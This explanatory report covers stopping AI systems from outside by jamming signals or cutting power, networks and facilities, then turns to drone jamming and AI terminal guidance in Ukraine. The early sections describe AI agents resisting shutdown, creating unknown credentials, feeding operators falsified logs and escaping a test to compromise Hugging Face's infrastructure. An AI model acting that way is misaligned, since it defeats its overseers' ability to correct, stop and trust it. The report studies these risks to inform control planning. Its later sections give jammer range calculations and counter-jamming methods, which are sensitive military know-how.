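# Signal denial and environmental shutdown as a last-resort control on AI

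## What does it mean to stop an AI system from outside?

Signal denial and environmental shutdown are two ways to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system from outside, without its cooperation. Signal denial blocks or hinders the radio, satellite or network signals the system uses. Environmental shutdown removes what the system runs on, such as electricity, computing hardware or cooling. Both are candidate last resorts in a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

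The everyday version of the idea, "just unplug it", is older than the term artificial intelligence. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC Third Programme broadcast on 15 May, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) imagined machines that think better than people do. He allowed that people might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". His point was that humanity would feel "greatly humbled" even if this worked, and he did not ask whether it would.

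Policymakers still suggest that people can simply turn an AI system off. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a meeting where UK foreign ministry officials asked that question. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that at a local level, "You literally unplug a cable", but that stopping an AI on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Both statements can be true because they concern systems that depend on different things in different places.

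### What a running AI system needs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, known as its weights, and people can copy it like any other file. The file does nothing by itself. A computer produces an answer or an action by loading the weights into its chips and running a long calculation on each new input. The chips need electricity, and they need cooling to remove the heat they produce. Many systems also need a communication link. Users reach a chatbot over the internet, and an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) also acts over the internet. A drone may take its orders by radio and its position from satellites.

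*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure an advanced AI would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, production, and power generation and distribution. Gruetzemacher argues that a system would need all five to function globally but could survive in one region with only some of them. Cutting off infrastructure could therefore end a system's worldwide reach but leave it running locally.

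The effect of a shutdown also depends on whether it interrupts training or serving. Training produces the model's weights and, for the most advanced models, uses very large clusters of chips. Serving is running the finished model. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, point out that serving takes far less computing than training. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Closing a training site may prevent the next model from being trained, but it does not stop copies of the current model that are already being served.

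The effect of cutting an AI system's network connection depends on where the model runs. A chatbot on a phone usually relies on a model in a distant data centre, so it stops working when the phone loses its connection. A drone or robotaxi can instead carry the model on board, along with a computer and a battery. If it can continue its task using only what it has on board, it is a self-contained system, and cutting its link may change very little.

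### Controls that rely on obedience

Much ordinary control over AI works through the model. A user instructs it to stop, or a developer trains it to accept correction. These methods are precise and require few resources, but they fail if the model does not comply.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews theoretical reasons to expect that some models will not obey a stop command. Continuing to run is useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals competently has an incentive to avoid being switched off. Perez cites theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that agents that meet fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or sometimes try to cause it to be pressed. Perez also cites a result by Benavoli and colleagues on penalizing disobedience. If a designer scores disobeying a stop command at minus P, any task worth more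 than P makes disobedience the better-scoring choice, however large the finite value of P. The designer therefore has to rank the stop command above every other objective instead of attaching a finite penalty to disobeying it.

Perez concludes that where nobody can assure that a mechanism inside an agent will stop it, regulation has to rely on limiting what the agent can do and on external layers of control that do not depend on its cooperation. Signal denial and environmental shutdown are two such layers. They may be needed even when a system does not resist. *Can't we just unplug it?* separates the mechanics of unplugging from the system's motives, since a system can be hard to switch off merely because it is fast, widely copied or indispensable.

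The term "kill switch" blurs the distinction. It can refer to any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, whether in software, hardware, the network or the power supply. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, a company would disable or throttle technical processes rather than throw a physical switch. Such a software switch does not need the model's consent, but it works only if the company's own computers are working and uncompromised.

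### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI as a six-rung ladder. A different actor carries out each response, and each can fail in a different way.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
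| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; withdrawal of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or access tokens that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
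| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the owners of shared data centres | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Signal denial means disconnecting the network, whether voluntarily or under compulsion. Environmental shutdown means shutting down a facility or cutting its grid supply. Grid disconnection is the last resort because it is the least precise and most costly measure. Colgan and colleagues consider it weak even in that role, partly because data centres have their own backup power.

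Colgan and colleagues use a deliberately modest main example. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the resulting agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments. The model's original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent, so it cannot shut the agent down. Withdrawing credentials does not work either, because the agent has created credentials that nobody has a full list of. It also feeds the firm falsified logs. The example is hypothetical, but Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

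The ladder's six chances to stop a system are not independent. If a capable system deceives its operators, that one deception can delay detection, discourage the developer from acting and keep officials from agreeing that control has been lost.

*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts measures by the layer of technology on which they act, whereas the ladder ranks them by severity. The article adds that every level of intervention has one or more owners, meaning those with the technical control to carry out a stop. They may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The action at each level can also be narrow or blunt. A network operator can block a single internet address or sever the connections among many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire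 building. A measure on a low rung of the ladder can therefore still be disruptive. Anyone who orders a stop has to know where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to check that it worked.

### Five conditions and a cost test

A cut stops an AI system only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone finds the hardware that the system is using.
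2. Someone can reach the cut-off, by hand or by remote command.
3. The order comes in time.
4. The cut removes something that the system needs.
5. No copy of the system and no spare supply takes over.

These conditions spell out and extend the "shutdown assumption" in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which is that people can identify dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within reach and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki think this assumption often holds for a model on known infrastructure. It is less reliable when several systems take part in the activity, because stopping one component may not stop the rest.

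Finding the hardware an AI system runs on can take days, even when the damage is obvious. In July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found ways to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it without knowing where it came from, and four days passed before OpenAI established that the agents were its own. Until then, Hugging Face could not have told anyone which servers to unplug. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats tracking hardware as a task in its own right, alongside controls on its use such as chip kill switches. James Petrie observes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, physically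 shielded and offline.

People may fail to use a stop switch even when it is within reach. Perez gives the example of a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and became caught in its steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man died ten days later. AI hazards are much harder to recognise, and people may have to detect the hazard, understand it and agree on a response before anyone acts. Automation can shorten this process. Axios describes a procedure that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, in which responders must pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Even so, Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

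Spare power supplies and copies are a particular obstacle to shutting down an AI system because engineers build them in on purpose. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that software engineers routinely plan for a service to survive if somebody pulls the power on some of its machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) specifies that an emergency shutdown at a data centre means unplugging both the primary and the backup supply. Copies elsewhere are harder to deal with. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher adds that a cut may only contain a system, because a dormant copy could start again once the power or the network returns. The cut therefore has to stay in place until someone has removed the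 threat.

Even a cut that works may do more harm than it prevents. Suppose a cut does harm C and has a probability p of preventing harm H, where p allows for the chance that the alarm is false. On average, the cut is worth making only if p × H is greater than C. Since people bear C whether or not the cut succeeds, an unreliable cut is justified only when C is small or H is very large.

C varies enormously. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response is limited to a single facility. The most severe is a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, which would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control of its own affairs. Even unplugging one whole data centre stops any important non-AI computing inside it, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*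 recommends keeping AI and non-AI computing apart and describes unplugging only the AI chips or servers.

### A chatbot and a drone

When a company runs a chatbot only on its own servers and nobody else has copied the weights, the company knows where the servers are, its staff can reach them, and every answer depends on them. Shutting down every copy works if somebody notices the problem early enough, and it mainly hurts the users. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The episode is evidence that an owner can cut off its own systems, though it may have to cut off more users than it intends to. It doesn't show that a shutdown would defeat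 a system that resisted, because neither model had escaped anyone's control.

An observer may see a drone in flight and still have no way to reach its battery or its computer. Perez found a similar pattern in a study of some 1,200 incidents of AI harm. Where the harm was physical and a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. Someone on the ground can still interfere with the drone's radio signals, though perhaps for only a few seconds. Radio noise strong enough to drown out those signals may stop the drone if it needs an operator's commands or a satellite position to complete its task, but the noise may also disturb other receivers nearby. If the drone can steer by its own camera and on-board computer, it does not need the signals that the noise blocks.

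## How does jamming work, and which machines does it stop?

A remotely operated drone may depend on three signals: commands from the operator, video sent back to the operator, and broadcasts from navigation satellites, such as those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the drone uses to calculate its position. Jamming overwhelms a receiver with radio noise so that it cannot pick up the signal it needs, while spoofing sends it a false signal that it accepts as real. Ground robots and uncrewed boats can use the same kinds of signal and have the same weaknesses.

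The noise has to reach the receiver, wherever the transmitter is. The textbook *EW 102* gives the example of a drone's video link, which a jammer can block only at the operator's ground station. To block the operator's commands, a jammer must produce strong noise at the drone itself, which may be kilometres from the station. A jammer beside a building may therefore cut off the commands to an approaching drone while the operator still receives its video.

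The effect of jamming depends on which signal is lost. According to *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, temporarily losing the command and video links is much less of a problem for an autonomous drone than for others. Without video, an operator can steer a drone only while it is in direct view. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, describes one experiment in which jamming the video channel had this effect. In another, jamming the satellite signals made drones drift, made them hard to control and disabled their automatic return to the launch point.

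Spoofing the command link means sending orders that the drone accepts as its operator's. The attacker must imitate the link's format, and a drone that checks each order for a secret code will reject the imitation. Many cheap drones have had little such protection. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre with 38 interviews, explains that anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could watch a drone's analogue video and work out its target. An operator's receiver that accepts any analogue picture on its channel could also display a false one.

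### How far a jammer reaches

Whether noise drowns a signal depends on how strong each is when it arrives at the receiver. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. If both travel through open space, the ratio is

J/S = (PJ·GJ / PT·GT) · (dT/dJ)²

J is the jamming power at the receiver, and S is the power of the wanted signal there. PJ and PT are the output powers of the jammer and the operator's transmitter. GJ and GT are their antenna gains, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver. dJ and dT are their distances from the receiver. The distances are squared because a radio wave spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance. The formula assumes that the receiver's antenna picks up both signals equally well and that all the noise falls within the link's channel.

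Suppose an operator with a 1-watt transmitter is flying a drone 10 km away. A 20-watt jammer has an equally good antenna, and the link fails when the noise is ten times stronger than the signal. If dJ is the jammer's distance from the drone in kilometers, the link fails up to the point where 20 × (10/dJ)² = 10, or about 14 km. The jammer can therefore break the link from farther away than the operator.

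Now suppose the radio spreads its signal across a wide band in a pattern the receiver knows. The receiver can recombine the signal, but most of the noise stays scattered. If this lets the link tolerate 100 times more noise, the link fails only at J/S = 1,000, and the jammer's reach falls to about 1.4 km. The jammer would need 2,000 watts to reach 14 km again.

When antennas are low, the wave that bounces off the ground partly cancels the direct one, so a different formula is needed. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses one in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance. With the figures above and antennas of equal height, this formula gives the jammer a reach of about 12 km against the ordinary link and 3.8 km against the spread one. Hills and buildings can block either signal completely.

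The operator's distance from the receiving radio matters as much as the jammer's. Warrington works through a case in which a jammer is 4 km from a ground radio and a second radio tries to reach that radio from 3 km away. The noise arrives about twice as strong as the signal. If the sender moves to within 2.5 km, its signal is at least as strong as the noise and can "burn through" it. A jamming crew that doesn't know where the operator is may therefore wrongly report that it has cut the link.

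A jammer also has to put its noise on the right frequency. *UAV Traffic Management* distinguishes spot jamming, which covers a single frequency, from barrage jamming, which covers a wide band but needs immense power. A sweep jammer moves its noise from one frequency to the next, which takes less power but lets some of the data through. *Methods for Calculating the Radio Jamming Zones of Jamming Transmitters* (Nahorniuk, 2026) adds the effect of spreading power across frequencies to the open-space formula. A jammer that spreads its power over a band 200 times wider than the link's channel puts only 1/200 of that power into the channel.

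A jammer's range shrinks sharply when its power is spread across many channels. Nahorniuk, who works at a Ukrainian military institute, calculates the range of a typical 50-watt jammer for protecting a single object, with its noise swept across 100 megahertz (MHz). The drone's operator is 5 km away with a 3-watt transmitter, a better antenna and a spread signal half a megahertz wide. The jammer reaches only about 90 metres. By the same formula, it would reach about 1.3 km if all its power fell in the right channel. Nahorniuk finds that the calculated zones agree with the known ranges of such equipment.

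A jammer can work with less power if its noise matches the signal format of the link. *UAV Traffic Management* cites work by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec, who used a simple programmable radio to jam two common remote-control systems. By matching the noise to each link's format, they disrupted it at lower jamming-to-signal ratios than a sweep jammer needs. However, the jammer's crew has to identify the format first, and a manufacturer can change it.

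### Satellite jamming and spoofing

Satellite positioning is often the easiest of the three signals to jam because the transmitters are so far away. A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 km up, and its antenna focuses its signal to the equivalent of roughly 500 watts. In open space, a 1-watt jammer about 28 km away would defeat a receiver that can tolerate noise 1,000 times stronger than the signal it receives from the satellite.

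An antenna with several elements can remove much of this advantage by combining their signals so that noise from a particular direction cancels out. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of the war in Ukraine for the French research institute Ifri, reports that Russia has fitted such antennas to its satellite navigation equipment, with more elements and better processors than before. Broadband noise has become largely ineffective against them, and electronic warfare has shifted towards spoofing and corrupted data packets that overload the receiver.

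An attacker spoofs a satellite receiver by sending imitations of the satellites' signals that are strong enough for the receiver to follow. The receiver then calculates a position that the attacker has chosen. It may not detect the error, in which case the machine continues towards the wrong place. With jamming, the receiver usually detects that it has lost its position, so the machine can switch to another way of navigating. Spoofing is an unreliable way to stop a machine because it changes where the machine goes but leaves it running.

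Jamming can disrupt a machine that has no operator if the machine depends on an outside signal. The Excalibur artillery shell, for example, steers itself to its target by GPS. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare cut its accuracy from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Jamming made more of the shells miss, but those shells still carried explosives and landed elsewhere.

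Jamming satellite navigation has no effect on a machine that doesn't use it. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine carry no GPS receiver. Their pilots navigate by the video feed, their knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions, so a jammer has to target the command and video links.

### What jamming has done to piloted drones in Ukraine

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small four-propeller aircraft that a pilot in video goggles flies directly into a target. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gathered estimates of their strike success rate from Ukrainian officers, operators and manufacturers. Its March 2025 paper, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, puts the rate at around 10 to 20% for drones without autonomous navigation and around 70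 to 80% for drones with software that steers the final approach using the drone's own camera.

Jamming explains only part of that gap. CSIS also attributes failures to pilot error, hills and buildings that cut the radio link, and the difficulty of hitting moving targets. Signals can arrive two or three seconds late, which makes steering and aiming harder. Navigation software helps with all of these problems as well as with jamming. Pilot skill alone also makes a large difference. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, whereas highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. These figures are estimates from interviews, some with people who make the software, and nobody compared the two kinds of drone under controlled conditions.

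*I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) separates the causes better. It reports an FPV team's own count of its results in the Donbas over six months in 2024 and 2025. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on the team as a volunteer.

| Result of the sortie | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| The drone hit its target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
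| The drone hit its target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought the drone down | about 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3% |
| Everything else, including pilot error and dead batteries | the remainder, at most about 10% |

Enemy jamming caused more than half of the team's failures. If the jammed drones would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, the team would have hit its target on about 62% of sorties instead of 43%. Jamming seriously reduced the team's success rate but was far from a complete defence.

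The count covers only one team in one of the most heavily contested parts of the front, and Jajcay does not give the number of sorties. It also leaves out missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference, and including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30%. But commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating, which increased losses. A quarter of the drones also had a fault that kept them from taking off.

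Jajcay found that FPV flights became "effectively impossible" when jammers were available and switched on. But most of the team's drones got past the enemy's jamming, so the jammers evidently did not cover every place at all times. CSIS describes portable Russian equipment that protects a valuable object within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger installations that disrupt signals over much wider areas. A small protected zone is useful against a drone that needs its pilot until the last moment, but a drone whose software locks on to the target from outside the zone can cross it without a link to its pilot.

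### How operators keep a link alive

The easiest way for an operator to counter jamming is to change frequency. The X2, an older drone from the American company Skydio, couldn't do this. It used fixed frequencies because Skydio had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when drones in Iraq and Afghanistan met little jamming. Skydio's staff told CSIS that in Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming caused communication failures and cut the drone's range. The company made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while it developed a model that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

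FPV drones went through the same change on a larger scale. In 2023 they mainly used two bands, around 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025, according to Molloy, they were using frequencies from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz, and many had moved to digital links that hop between frequencies in a pattern the receiver knows. A jammer that spreads its power over 900 MHz instead of 100 MHz has a third of the reach, which would cut Nahorniuk's 90 metres to 30. The alternative is to deploy many more jammers. Molloy finds that both sides have kept adapting, but that jamming along the front still doesn't cover the full range of frequencies.

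Operators can also shorten the distance the signal has to travel by using a relay. This is a second radio, often on another drone, that picks up the commands and resends them at full strength. In the earlier example, replacing the operator's direct signal from 10 km away with a 1-watt relay 1 km from the drone would cut the jammer's reach from 14 km to 1.4 km. A relay high above the ground can also pass signals over a hill. However, someone can jam the relay's own receiver or shoot down the aircraft carrying it.

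Some machines are controlled over civilian networks. Molloy reports that a growing number of drones carry SIM cards for Ukrainian mobile networks, so that pilots can control them over the mobile internet. Ukraine's uncrewed boats rely largely on Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service. Ground robots also use Starlink but lose the connection under foliage, and Kostiuk and colleagues identify unreliable communication as the main constraint on these vehicles. Most ground robots still need an operator within line of sight, and they are among the machines in the war most vulnerable to a cut in the link.

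The most complete defence against jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel through the cable as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that the company had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. The technology spread from 2024. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March that year, and Ukrainian forces had copied them within a week. By January 2026 the drones' typical range was 15 to 25 km. Later reports put it at 40 to 50 km, with Russia extending it to up to 65 km.

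The cable also lets a pilot fly the drone where radio doesn't reach, such as down a stairwell or into a basement. The drone can land beside a road and wait for a vehicle, since it has no radio transmitter to drain its battery. Jammers can't stop these drones, so defenders have to destroy them physically, and a soldier told Molloy there was now "a huge demand for hunting shotguns".

Fibre-optic drones have their own weaknesses. The heavy spool reduces how much the drone can carry and makes it less agile, and the cable snags on trees and other obstacles. In the Russian region of Kursk, drones had to fly so slowly through vegetation that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot them down. Jajcay adds that a pilot cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling the cable, and that several drone operators resisted using these drones. The Kyiv Independent also reported in 2026 that the price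 of a 50 km spool had risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. The price has limited how many fibre-optic drones Russian units can use, and Ukraine relies on them far less.

The cable on a fibre-optic drone prevents anyone from stopping it by radio, but the drone still needs its pilot until the end of the flight. It fails if the cable breaks or if someone finds the pilot.

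Most drones still use radio, which can be jammed, but jamming does not stop drones that are controlled through fibre-optic cable or can find their own way to a target. Ukraine's defences have therefore moved towards guns and interceptor drones. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that the fibre-optic drone "rendered obsolete" the contest between drones and jammers in 2024. This is too sweeping if it means drones in general, and they write elsewhere that fibre has "partially neutralized" jamming equipment. They also call electronic warfare essential to the survival and movement of troops, because it can disrupt the enemy's communications and satellite positioning before an attack.

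The same experience leads them to favour many small, reprogrammable jammers close to the troops over a few powerful central ones. They expect today's cheap models to fail soon against new communication technology. A jammer kept in reserve for an emergency may therefore stop a particular drone this year but be useless against next year's model, and its owners won't know unless they keep testing it.

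### Harm to bystanders and to the jammer's own side

Radio noise affects every receiver in range that uses the same frequencies. Satellite positioning is the worst case, because airliners, ships and drones all rely on the same few signals. Aircraft are especially exposed because of their height. An airliner 10 km up has a direct line of sight to transmitters up to about 400 km away, so no hill or building shields it. On the assumptions used above for a GPS receiver, a 100-watt jammer would reach about 280 km. Airliners have other ways to navigate, but the crew has to notice the problem and switch to them.

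Ships use satellite positions to steer and to tell other vessels where they are, so spoofing can mislead a ship's own crew and the crews around it at the same time. In a narrow channel, a ship may run aground before anyone checks the false position against the radar or the view from the bridge.

Jamming the command link can be more selective, but drones often share their frequencies with other equipment. The anti-drone guns that *SoK* lists transmit on GPS frequencies and on unlicensed bands, which also carry Wi-Fi. Jamming drones with SIM cards would do more harm, because it would mean jamming the mobile network that nearby civilians use for emergency calls. A drone that loses its link in the air may also fall on people below.

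Jamming also disrupts drones on the jammer's own side. When Ukrainian forces warned Jajcay's team before jamming, the team kept its drones on the ground, sometimes for several hours. Without a warning, the drones fell out of the sky, which accounts for the 3% of sorties in the team's count. Infantry with portable jammers often switched them on when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. Enemy jammers also grounded the enemy's own drones.

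Coordination can reduce these losses, but it takes time and detailed planning. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that jamming can bring down an army's own communications network, and that commanders may have to coordinate its use down to the level of a platoon, a unit of a few dozen soldiers.

Using a jammer also endangers its crew, since a strong transmitter is easy to locate. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian forces systematically find Ukrainian electronic-warfare positions with drones, then strike them with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones. Ukrainian drone teams do much the same. One interviewee told Molloy that they often send a single drone to destroy the jamming station, and the other drones follow once it has gone silent.

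## What happens when a machine can finish its task without a link?

A drone with on-board guidance can steer itself without a signal, using a camera, a small computer and image-recognition software. Most of these drones still need a pilot for part of the flight, so a jammer can stop them at one stage and have no effect a few seconds later.

### From lock-on to impact

Ukrainian manufacturers explained to CSIS how their guidance modules work. The steps below combine their accounts of both VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems, and a module from the company The Fourth Law.

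1. The operator unlocks the targeting function with a PIN. The pilot then flies the drone towards the target area by radio, using its video feed.
2. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. The drone flies straight on and may come out on the far side of the jammed area, where the pilot regains control.
3. The pilot finds a target in the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the target, and the on-board computer takes over.
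4. One program follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. A neural network, a program trained on many example images, keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves.
5. The link drops, either because of jamming or because the drone has descended behind a hill. The drone keeps steering by its own camera until it hits. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the point of aim slightly.

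A person chooses the target in step 3. Jamming that starts before this choice stops the drone from attacking, because the pilot cannot pick a target without a picture. Once the target is chosen, jamming no longer stops the drone but does prevent the pilot from correcting the aim or calling off the attack, so it can leave people with less control over the machine than they had before.

The distance at which the software can lock on determines how far out the jamming has to start. CSIS puts the average distance for target recognition in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, gives the same 1 km for its module and says the module can then operate by itself for up to 3 km. A portable Russian jammer that reaches 300 metres would need about 11 times as much power to reach 1 km in open space.

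Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, interviewed a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. Mex said the strike would have been impossible without the guidance system. The pilot could place a marker when the drone was 2 to 3 km from a vehicle, and the system would adjust to the vehicle as it approached. This is one pilot's account of a success, and people in the industry told the same reporters that the software often still needs improvement.

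### Finding the way without satellites

Locking on to an image only helps once the target is in view. A drone that flies tens or hundreds of kilometres also has to track its position, and jamming or spoofing can make satellite positioning unreliable. Many long-range drones now find their position by comparing camera images with stored maps instead.

The Ukrainian defence ministry described the method in June 2026, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The crew loads detailed satellite images into the drone's computer before the flight. In the air, software finds the drone's position by searching those images for the place where the roads, rivers and shape of the land best match the camera's view.

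Between matches, the drone can estimate its movement from how the ground shifts from one camera frame to the next, a method called visual odometry. Its errors accumulate, so a drone that misjudges distance by 1% will be 1 km off after 100 km. A new match with the map removes the accumulated error. Neither method uses a radio signal that could be jammed or spoofed.

Ukraine's long-range attack drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic-warfare equipment about 60 km wide along the border. An industry representative told CSIS that some use map-matching to follow a planned route, which usually has more than 1,000 waypoints. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025. Russian drone experts say it navigates by stored maps and image recognition, while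 its operators choose the targets.

These drones differ in which part of the flight they can complete alone. A small attack drone with a guidance module needs its pilot on the way to the target but not for the final approach. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, could fly parts of its route alone when CSIS studied it, but an operator mainly steered the final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the link kept working that far inside Russia. Jamming near the target might therefore stop a Lyutyi but not the smaller drone.

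Some tasks need a link even when the machine can navigate without one. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once, and the company told CSIS that it passed. On a later flight, the V-BAT travelled 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the battery's coordinates for a rocket strike. The drone flew there without GPS, but the mission would still have failed if a jammer had blocked its report.

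On-board guidance also makes the drone depend on its camera. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that degrade ordinary optical sensors, and a camera above open water or fresh snow has few landmarks to match. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse recognition software, according to Euromaidan Press, and both armies use inflatable decoys. The Ukrainian ministry says its software can detect decoys from their shape, surface and heat, though this is its own claim about a weapon it uses. There is no comparable measurement of how often the stripes work.

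### How much does on-board guidance improve a drone's chances?

The CSIS success rates, around 10–20% without autonomous navigation and around 70–80% with it, come from interviews, not a controlled test. Several people from different military organisations and companies told CSIS the figures were correct, so the estimate was at least widely shared.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting rate. CSIS describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20% to 70–80%. If the starting rate were 10%, the increase would be at least sevenfold. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so reaching 70–80% would multiply their rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Nover's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who in 2024 gave 30–50% as the rate for manually controlled drones in general and predicted that the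 new drones would reach about 80%.

The figures also don't measure how much of a jammer's protection the modules remove, because the modules help with other problems too. Removing enemy jamming alone would have raised the success rate of Jajcay's team by less than half, much less than a fourfold gain.

A success in these figures can also be an imprecise hit. According to CSIS, drone operators expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so the drone will probably reach a tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it. People also still chose the targets. The 70–80% rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine could find a target, decide whether it is the right one and attack it without help.

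### How common are these drones?

On-board guidance was rare until recently. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones its industry built that year. Pavlov and Hunder reported that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026, and from that spring they struck Russian convoys relentlessly. Axe considers the jamming problem that Jajcay encountered "largely solved". The article reports yearly production of millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of longer-range drones, but these totals include drones without guidance,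 so they do not show what share can finish an attack alone.

Cost is unlikely to hold the technology back. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module, which includes a camera and a small computer, costs around $50 to $100. That would add 14% to 29% to the price of a $350 FPV drone. The module's cost is the maker's own figure from early 2025, but even a module several times as expensive could pay for itself if it saved a few drones per target.

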